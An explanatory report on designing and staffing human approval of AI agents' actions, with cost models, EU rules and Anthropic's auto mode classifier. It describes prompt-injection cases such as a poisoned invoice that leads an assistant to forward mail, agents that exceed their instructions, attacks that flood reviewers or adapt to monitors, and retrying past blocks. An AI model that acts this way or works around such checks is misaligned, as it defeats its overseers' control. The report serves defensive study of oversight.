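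In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. If the bookkeeper asks her assistant for a list and it requests permission to forward mail, that request is unexpected, and she has a fair chance of stopping it when the assistant rarely asks for anything. But if the assistant also asks before opening each message, the forwarding request may be the sixtieth she has seen that morning, and she is more likely to miss it.

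## How should an approval step be designed?

An approval step should interrupt the user rarely, show them what the action will actually do, and give the agent permission for that action only. The test evidence is strongest for showing users more information. In one study, people approved 55% of harmful requests when they saw a short description, and 24% when they also saw how the request related to the agent's earlier steps. There is less evidence on when to interrupt, and the approach to limiting what an approval covers comes from banking.

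### Four ways to involve a person

Designers have four main options, which they can combine. In the bookkeeper's mailbox they would work like this:

- Approve every action. She approves each search, each opened message and each email sent. Every action gets a review, but a harmful request arrives among dozens of harmless ones.
- Approve a plan. She approves the steps before the assistant starts. One decision covers the whole task, but she makes it before the assistant has read the poisoned invoice.
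- Approve risky actions only. The assistant reads freely and asks before it sends, forwards or deletes anything. She sees few requests, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky.
- Watch and interrupt. The assistant doesn't ask, and she can stop it at any time. She has to be watching at the right moment and react before the action finishes.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Interviews cannot show how many attacks these practices stop.

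*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping a problematic action as much once it was visible. Interviews and comments suggested that people stepped in when they recognised that a moment needed their judgement, and that having a stop button was not enough.

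Planning therefore seems to help mainly by keeping the agent out of trouble. Participants' own ratings didn't favour any one strategy overall.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching each kind of risky action, such as moving money, deleting files or messaging outsiders, to an explicit form of oversight. This recommendation is sensible, but it is based on argument rather than test results.

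### When a question is worth asking

Asking for approval pays when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices and refuses, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. This is a simple use of expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, trace the use of such models for single decisions by software to the researcher Eric Horvitz.

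Suppose a request to forward mail has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, a harmful request would cause a $5,000 loss, and interrupting the reviewer costs $1. A reviewer who catches 14% of harmful requests, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, prevents an average loss of $0.70 per request, which is less than the interruption costs. A reviewer who catches 60%, as in the simulated day of 18 actions, prevents $3.00. Asking for approval saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of harmful requests.

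Software can also block the action without asking. The table gives the average cost per request of each choice.

| Choice | Reviewer catches 14% | Reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Let the action run | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Ask | $5.30 | $3.00 |
| Block | Value of the lost action | Value of the lost action |

If an action is worth less than $3.00 to the company, blocking it is cheaper than asking the better reviewer to approve it. Asking the weaker reviewer is never the cheapest choice.

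The rule leaves out harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If she refuses 5% of harmless requests and each refusal costs $10 in delay, asking costs about $0.50 more. Most companies also have to guess *p* and *L*, but rough guesses are often enough. If an action can lose at most $20 and the risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is at most two cents, so even a perfect reviewer wouldn't justify a $1 interruption.

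The catch rate also depends on how often the software requests approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and concludes that too many requests can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests, so the paper argues for limiting how many reach her.

The two catch rates above can be used to estimate how much selection could help, although they come from different studies. Suppose the bookkeeper catches 60% of harmful actions when software shows her only selected actions, and 14% when it shows her everything. Selection then stops more attacks than showing her everything if the software selects more than about 23% of the harmful actions, since 60% of 23% is about 14%. Even a crude list of risky actions might select that many.

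### Placing checks in a long task

In a paper at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Zhou and colleagues worked out where to put checks in a multi-step task. They first watched eight people review agents' work. When the final result looked wrong, the reviewers usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps.

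The model turns this into expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*(confirm) + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ*ₘ* P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose *i*+1 to *m* + correct *m* + redo *m* to *j* + *V*(*m*−1)]

Here *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end with the best placement of later checks. The software calculates these times backwards from the last step and picks the schedule with the shortest total expected time.

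Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred checks along the way.

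Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the saving would be smaller for an agent that usually gets things right. The experiment also compared the schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that the model places checks better than a simple rule such as "every four steps". The paper uses simulations to compare the schedule with other schedules.

The model is a poor guide to attacks because it minimises time and does not account for harm. In the image-editing task, the agent got each of 12 steps right 91% of the time, and redoing a step took ten seconds. A check after step 6 avoids about 60 seconds of rework if an error occurs in the first six steps, which happens in 43% of runs, so it saves about 26 seconds on average. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, the check would save about 0.4 seconds, less than the time needed to read the screen. The model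 would therefore remove checks when harmful actions are rare but severe.

It also assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they check it, and that all earlier steps are correct after a check. In the first study, people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy, but leave this to future work.

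### A clearer record of what the agent did

A well-timed approval request still fails if the screen doesn't help the reviewer answer it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser under supervision. The agents' mistakes were unintentional, and no attacker was involved.

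In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could read a full record of the agent's steps, with screenshots. They found the record long and repetitive. In the hardest task, which was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

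The second study tested three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. An answer with citations linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family was bringing no guests. People could still open the full record.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
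|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited answer | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, and each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand, and an automatic summary might leave out the assumption that matters. People's explanations are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable and still contain a bad step, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

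For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface organised around requirements and assumptions. People using it found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful in a study of this size. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A tidier display can therefore save time but also make people more confident in mistaken approvals. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that an interface should also warn users when the evidence displayed can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

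### Showing the consequence of the whole workflow

Some harmful actions look harmless even to a careful reviewer, because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the bookkeeper's. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user allowed emails to the auditor and the file has an ordinary name.

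The Cumulative Consent Ledger, proposed in November 2026, puts four things on the approval screen: the user's original restriction in her own words; the exact tool, file and recipient; one sentence on the combined effect; and links to the recorded steps behind that sentence. In the proposal's example, the user reads that the attachment contains material from the full invoice records and would go to the auditor. The sentence doesn't label the action a violation, so she still has to compare the action with her restriction.

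Ordinary software builds the sentence from a record of tool calls, not from the agent's own account. When the agent makes a new file from several sources, the file's record includes the origins of every source, much as CaMeL's tags do.

Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the screen, 20 people on each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
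|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence may also help. It lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the study can't rule out that it makes no difference. When the violation depended on a chain through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the new screen.

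People took about 17 seconds longer to review the fullest screen than the short description, which costs $0.14 at $30 an hour. In the $5,000 example, the higher catch rate would prevent another $1.54 of loss per request. But people also refused 5.8 percentage points more of the harmless requests, which would cancel the gain if each wrong refusal cost more than about $24. These estimates depend on the study's rates, measured when half the requests were harmful, also holding in an office.

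The monitoring software can also block actions by itself. In tests with two small open models, it cut runs with a harmful effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Attacks adapted to the monitor in advance raised the first agent's harmful runs from 6 to 12. When the record of events was incomplete and the monitor blocked every uncertain action, that agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

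Hossain and colleagues suggest letting monitoring software block clear violations and send people only the cases it can't decide. In a separate check, the software was undecided on two of 120 harmless actions. At that rate, a person would get about 17 cases per 1,000 harmless actions, few enough to read. Nobody has tested this division of work with people. The study also didn't include wrong summaries, and a confident but wrong summary above the approve button could mislead a reviewer who trusts it.

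### Tying an approval to one action

Suppose the bookkeeper approves forwarding three invoices to her accountant, and the software records only that she approved forwarding. The assistant could then change the recipient or the attachments before sending, or use the same approval again an hour later. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yang Wang on cases where a coding agent takes a different action from the one its user approved.

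Banks had a similar problem with online payments. A code that proves only that a customer is present could approve a payment to anyone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore requires "dynamic linking". For online payments that need strong authentication, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank may accept each code only once and must protect the information on the customer's screen from alteration.

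The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as suitable. EU lawmakers are replacing the wider payment rules, but most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

A customer can also approve a batch of payments with one code, which must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) pointed out that a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Nobody can check that many on a screen. The wording also ties the code to the total, not each payee's share, so moving money between listed payees would change neither the total nor the list. An approval for a batch of emails should therefore tie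 each message to its own recipient.

### An approval step for the mailbox

The bookkeeper's assistant could use the same method:

1. The assistant writes a tool call to forward three invoices. The software pauses it.
2. The software builds the approval screen from the call itself, with the full address and the three attachments. It doesn't use the assistant's description, which may be wrong. In the Magentic-UI study, one log listed three items added to a shopping cart that had received only two, and the participant believed the log.
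3. She approves, and a trusted program signs the details:

 σ = Sign(tool, recipient, contents, user, session, one-time number, expiry)

4. Just before sending, the software compares the call with the signed details. If the address or a single character of an attachment has changed, it refuses and asks again.
5. It marks the one-time number as used, so the approval can't authorise a second email.

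The expiry limits how long an unused approval stays valid, because a correct decision can become wrong within hours, for example if the accountant leaves the firm or a supplier reports a stolen mailbox. The EU regulation sets no lifetime for a payment code; its five-minute limit applies to inactivity after a customer logs in to an account. A few minutes would suit an email that is ready to send. A very short limit would make a slow agent ask for approval twice.

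People approved fewer harmful requests when they saw the exact details and the history. Single use, expiry and the final comparison have no measured benefit, but if the software is correct, they prevent a changed or repeated action from running under an old approval. Hossain and colleagues included binding in their system but did not measure its separate effect.

Payment fraud shows that an approval step can fail when the person approving is deceived. *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (The Paypers, 2026) reports a webinar in which Karl Illing of msg for banking said that card payments with strong authentication have around half the fraud rate of those without. That comparison covers the whole authentication process, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the approval step, and the two groups of payments may differ in other ways. Illing also said that around 70% of fraud in credit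 transfers involves customers who are deceived into authorising the transfer themselves.

The bookkeeper could make the same mistake. If she believes a false message about her accountant's new address, she will approve the email the attacker wants, and every check on the signed details will pass. The software could at least show her that the address came from an email received that morning and isn't in the company's address book.

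## What does human review cost as use grows?

The cost of human review rises with the number of actions, and reviewing all of them soon takes more people than a company is likely to hire. At 10,000 actions an hour and 20 seconds per review, a company needs about 70 reviewers. If software approves 90% of the actions automatically, seven reviewers may be enough, but they will see a harmful action only if the software selects it for review.

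### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose agents take *A* actions an hour, each review lasts *s* seconds, and reviewers spend a share *u* of their paid time reviewing. The number of reviewers is

*N* = *A* × *s* ÷ 3,600 ÷ *u*

If reviewers must check 10,000 actions an hour at 20 seconds each, every hour creates 55.6 hours of review work. If they spend 80% of their time reviewing, the company needs 69.4 reviewers, which rounds up to 70.

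Twenty seconds is a reasonable assumption. In the approval-screen test by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description and 38.6 seconds with a full log.

A bookkeeper who approves 60 requests in a morning spends only 20 minutes on them. But an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, so a company running 28 of them nonstop has about 10,000 actions an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take two and a half people per agent.

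If software approves 90% of the requests, the formula gives 6.9 reviewers, or seven. That is too few if the remaining requests take longer than average to review, which they probably do because the software approves the easy ones. For example, if nine requests in ten take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 155 seconds, the average is still 20 seconds, but the 1,000 hard requests left each hour would need 54 reviewers.

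### The price of a caught attack

At an illustrative wage of $40 an hour, 70 reviewers cost $2,800 an hour, or $0.28 per action. If one action in 10,000 is an attack, one attack arrives every hour. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about one every seven hours, at a cost of about $20,600 per attack stopped.

Full-time reviewers might catch a smaller share of attacks. The testers' catch rate was about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and a reviewer who handles 144 requests an hour gets through 50 in 21 minutes. At a 5% catch rate, each caught attack costs $56,000.

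The table compares several arrangements, all with 10,000 actions and one attack an hour. The last two columns add the reviewers' wages to the average loss from missed attacks. The 16.3- and 33.2-second rows use the times and catch rates of the shortest and the most protective screens in the Hossain study. The selective row assumes that software picks out half the attacks and that reviewers catch 60% of those.

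| Arrangement | Reviewers | Attacks caught | Wages per attack caught | Hourly cost if an attack loses $5,000 | Hourly cost if an attack loses $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0% | – | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| All actions, 20 s, tired reviewers | 70 | 5% | $56,000 | $7,550 | $50,300 |
| All actions, 20 s, average testers | 70 | 13.6% | $20,600 | $7,120 | $46,000 |
| All actions, 16.3 s | 57 | 45% | $5,100 | $5,030 | $29,780 |
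| All actions, 33.2 s | 116 | 75.8% | $6,100 | $5,850 | $16,740 |
| One action in ten, 20 s | 7 | 30% | $930 | $3,780 | $35,280 |

Selective review has by far the lowest cost per caught attack, but it misses 70% of attacks. If each attack causes a $5,000 loss, selective review is the only arrangement that costs less than no review. If each attack causes a $50,000 loss, the slowest review of everything is the cheapest overall. Selective review and the slowest review of everything cost the same when the loss per attack is about $9,500.

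That figure is only a rough guide, because the catch rates come from different studies and attacks are much rarer here than in the Hossain study. The two screens also showed different information, so the extra 17 seconds don't account for the whole gain. A manager who shortens reviews to save wages should still expect reviewers to pay somewhat less attention.

The table also leaves out harmless actions that reviewers refuse. People who used the most protective screen refused 14.2% of harmless actions. At 10,000 actions an hour, that would be about 1,420 wrong refusals. If each cost the company $10 in delay, they would add $14,200 an hour, about three times the reviewers' wages.

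### Waiting for a decision

Requests don't arrive at even intervals, so a reviewer who can keep up on average will still have a queue at times. The simplest model has one reviewer and requests that arrive at random. If requests arrive at rate λ and the reviewer can handle them at rate μ, the average time from request to decision is

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

With 20-second reviews, μ is three per minute. When the reviewer is busy half the time, a decision takes 40 seconds on average, including the review. At 90% load it takes 200 seconds, and at 95% it takes 400. Going from 90% to 95% load therefore doubles the average decision time while increasing the work by only about 6%.

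Many requests wait longer than the average. In this model, the chance that a decision takes longer than *t* is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*). After five minutes, 22% of requests would still be undecided at 90% load, and 47% at 95% load. A company that cancels requests after five minutes therefore needs to keep the load well below 90%.

Uneven review times add further delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation as a single queue for human attention, in which AI drafts the work and people check it. Sending more work through AI can change the length of the queue in several ways, including by making review times more variable. The standard formula for this is

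*W* = E[*S*] + λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ))

where *S* is the time one review takes, E means the average, and ρ is the load. Squaring *S* gives long reviews extra weight. In the example with reviews of 5 and 155 seconds, the average review still takes 20 seconds, but the average time to a decision at 90% load rises from 200 to 566 seconds. The quick requests get stuck behind the slow ones.

Several reviewers who share one queue do much better than one working alone. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, uses this version of the model to plan staffing. In the earlier example, seven reviewers receive 1,000 requests an hour. With all seven working, a decision takes about 27 seconds on average. If one goes on a break, it takes about 56 seconds. If two are away, the other five can handle only 900 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour until someone returns.

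The staffing formula can therefore mislead a company that sets *u* at 80%. If reviewers spend the other 20% of their time waiting for requests, the queue stays short. If they spend it on meetings and meals, they have almost no slack, and any busy period produces a backlog.

### Idle agents and night cover

If an agent works for ten seconds between actions and must wait 20 seconds for each review, it is idle two thirds of the time, even with its own reviewer. Review then adds ten minutes to a task of 30 actions. With a shared reviewer at 90% load, it would add 100 minutes, compared with the 90 seconds that a model-based check added in the earlier example. The simple queue model overstates the backlog when there are only a few agents, because a waiting agent sends no new requests, and much of the effect is instead that the agents finish less work.

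Waiting for human approval can cause longer delays at night. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If it had stopped for approval at 10.05 p.m. and nobody had looked until 8 a.m., it would have done almost no work overnight.

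A night reviewer for those seven hours would cost $280 at the same wage, however many questions the agent sent. If the reviewer covered one agent that sent three questions, each question would cost about $93. If the reviewer covered many agents, the $280 would be divided among them.

To staff one review desk around the clock, a company needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Seven desks would need about 30 people and cost $2.5 million a year, while seventy would need 294 people and cost $24.5 million.

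The alternative is to decide in advance what happens when no reviewer answers. *SARC* compares the expected wait for a review with the time before an action becomes harder to undo. If the wait is longer, the company has to add reviewers, send them fewer requests or block that kind of action. The design also requires software to refuse any action that no reviewer can reach in time. Refusing works for an email that can wait until morning but less well for an urgent payment, and an attacker could still disrupt work by filling the queue with requests.

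Automatic approval after a long wait would be more dangerous. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assigns two costs to each request for human review, a fixed cost for the reviewer's labour and a delay cost that rises more steeply as the queue grows. Software that minimised only these costs and ordinary errors could lower its total cost by approving more doubtful actions when reviewers were busy, so an attacker could benefit from flooding the queue.

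### What companies did when the volume grew

Before Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built a prototype of selective review that sent each pending action to a small model. The prototype automatically approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, as in the staffing example, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Vorwerck reports no catch rate for the prototype, so nobody outside Nuro can tell how many of the approved actions were harmful. The account is also a customer story published by Anthropic, whose product replaced the prototype.

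When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on Zhou's behalf, he still checks each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete whole folders. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, approves each tool call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. These engineers focus their attention on actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse.

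The best measurements of growth come from ordinary code review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026; a different team from the developers of AttriGuard) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews.

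| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed automatically | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. He et al. conclude that the load per reviewer doubled, but their ratio seems to include pull requests that no person reviewed. If only those with human review count, the increase is probably closer to 1.6 times.

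The total number of reviews with written comments grew by about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. People at this company therefore handled the extra volume by approving more pull requests without comment and leaving the rest to machines.

Delays also grew. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from the first edit to the final decision. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same figure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped human review. These are elapsed hours, which include coding, nights and weekends, so they can't replace the 20 seconds in the staffing formula.

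AI may not have caused the whole doubling. Developers chose when to start using it, and the study's main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools. The reviewers faced the extra volume whatever its cause.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by a disproportionate number of fixes. But these measures depend on somebody noticing a fault. If an attacker planted a hidden weakness in the code through an injected instruction, and no reviewer saw it, nobody would reverse the change.

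Public code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related software projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents came into use, to below 30%, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

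If use grows and a company doesn't hire more reviewers, the share of work they can review has to fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) derives this for an institution that caps its weekly review time at *K* hours. If each week's submissions would take *D* hours to review, and the backlog can't grow without limit, people can review at most *K*/*D* of the work in the long run. A team with just enough time to review everything today could review 12.5% after three years in which the volume doubled annually. The paper supports such a cap because it stops rising demand from reducing the time for each review. As the reviewed share falls, the rule for choosing cases becomes more important.

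### What constant reviewing does to people

The staffing formula doesn't account for changes in a reviewer's performance over the day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work itself makes people worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that when a machine does most of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the details, but still has to take over in the rare and difficult cases.

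Agents add to this difficulty because they produce more steps than a person can read. Reviewers then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a fluent explanation is correct. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers may treat users' approvals as evidence of success when they train the next model. If tired reviewers approve explanations because they are fluent, training will reward fluency, and the next model's mistakes will be harder to spot.

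The paper reports no new experiment. Anthropic's test is consistent with its claim that reviewers' attention falls within a session. The claim that reviewers lose their skills over months relies partly on studies of other activities, such as essay writing with AI, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that reviewers can't learn. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more hidden defects after they saw how their earlier solutions had performed.

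Several of the proposed remedies, such as compulsory breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, would reduce the time each person spends reviewing. If these cut the share of paid time spent on review from 80% to 60%, the company would need 93 reviewers instead of 70 to check all 10,000 actions, or ten instead of seven if it reviewed only selected actions. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the action. The bookkeeper does benefit whenever she is waiting for the assistant to finish her own work.

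Planting known harmful requests in the review queue costs much less. The company counts how many each reviewer refuses, and the software would never carry out the planted requests. If one request in 100 is planted, the reviewing work grows by about 1%. A full-time reviewer would see about 58 planted requests a week, enough to tell a 60% catch rate from a 14% one. Planting might also keep reviewers more alert by making harmful requests less rare. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

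*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends planted errors, and a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. Above that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper gives no test results for this advice, but following it would stop a company from quietly handling growth through faster, less careful approvals.

### What EU law requires

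The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including certain systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A tool that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but a mailbox assistant that lists invoices probably would not. Some people already hide text in résumés to manipulate applicant-ranking tools.

The Act's oversight rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and overrule its output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

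The article generally doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a company doesn't need 70 reviewers just to comply. It also sets no maximum workload and no minimum review time or catch rate. In *SARC*'s interpretation, a company can measure from its queue whether oversight is effective. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since most people in the study by Li and colleagues missed the attacks even when alerts interrupted them.

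The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

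A second reviewer doubles the labour. Working independently, two reviewers who each catch 60% of wrong matches would together catch 84%, but two who each catch 13.6% would catch only 25%. The gain is smaller if both miss the same cases, which is likely when they see the same image on the same screen.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, including safety components, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

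## Can an automated reviewer take the place of a person?

An automated reviewer can take over the routine approvals that people tend to click through, but it can't yet replace a careful person where a wrong approval would do serious damage. Anthropic and OpenAI run the two best-documented reviewers, and both companies warn that theirs offers no guarantee.

A model can check every action at any hour, which no affordable team of human reviewers can do. One model also did far better than Anthropic's 1,053 testers, but the test used commands Anthropic had picked because they were clearly dangerous. Ambiguous actions and determined attackers are harder to deal with.

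### How auto mode handles an action

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a trial version, mainly for people who would otherwise switch permission checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Input check. A detector scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as a file or a web page. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the detector adds a warning to it.
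2. Fixed rules. Ordinary software passes actions that can do little harm, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder.
3. First stage. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. This is a language model that gives a one-word verdict, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. Second stage. If the first verdict is to block, the same model gets the same material again and reasons before it decides.
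5. Refusal. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the refusal with a reason, and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.

A warning reduces utility less than detectors that delete suspicious sentences, but the agent still reads the planted text. The fixed rules save time and computation, but they let a harmful edit inside the project folder go unreviewed until somebody looks at the changes. Anthropic accepts this because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can undo an edit.

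Users' own rules could have made the classifier pointless. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run practically any command. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but software first removes the agent's explanations and all tool results. This prevents a misguided agent's explanations, such as a claim that the user has already agreed, from leading the classifier to approve an action. It also keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the classifier directly.

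If a reviewer like this checked the bookkeeper's assistant, it would receive her request for a list of invoices, followed by a call to forward her financial mail to an outside address. It wouldn't receive the poisoned invoice, but it could still detect the problem because nothing in her request covers forwarding.

The missing information matters more if she asks the assistant to send the list to her accountant at the address in the accountant's last message. The classifier's input includes an address but doesn't show which email it came from. CaMeL's tags keep that information. Anthropic describes the same loss with job numbers, where the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up.

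When Anthropic also gave the classifier the explanations and tool results, it got worse at detecting agents that overstepped their instructions, possibly because a longer record is harder to judge. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

Delegating part of a job to a second agent needs a separate check, because the instructions that agent receives appear where a user's message would be, which makes everything it does look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, then reviews the second agent's actions at the end in case something it read along the way hijacked it.

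### When control returns to a person

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. If she approves the pending action, auto mode resumes.

The limit matters because a blocked agent can try again. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 98% of the time. Retries are probably less dangerous in practice, because a classifier that has blocked one action will often block a similar one.

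Some runs have no user to ask, such as a job that a script starts overnight. In March, auto mode ended these runs when they reached the limit. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This lets a long job continue after a few mistaken blocks, but it removes the limit on attempts when nobody is watching. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

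### The first published results

Anthropic published these figures in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from the work of Anthropic employees. The second stage reduced the number of wrong blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also cleared about 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the thefts that the first stage had correctly flagged.

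OpenAI made a similar choice when it trained a model to review code. It accepted a slightly lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that bothers them too often.

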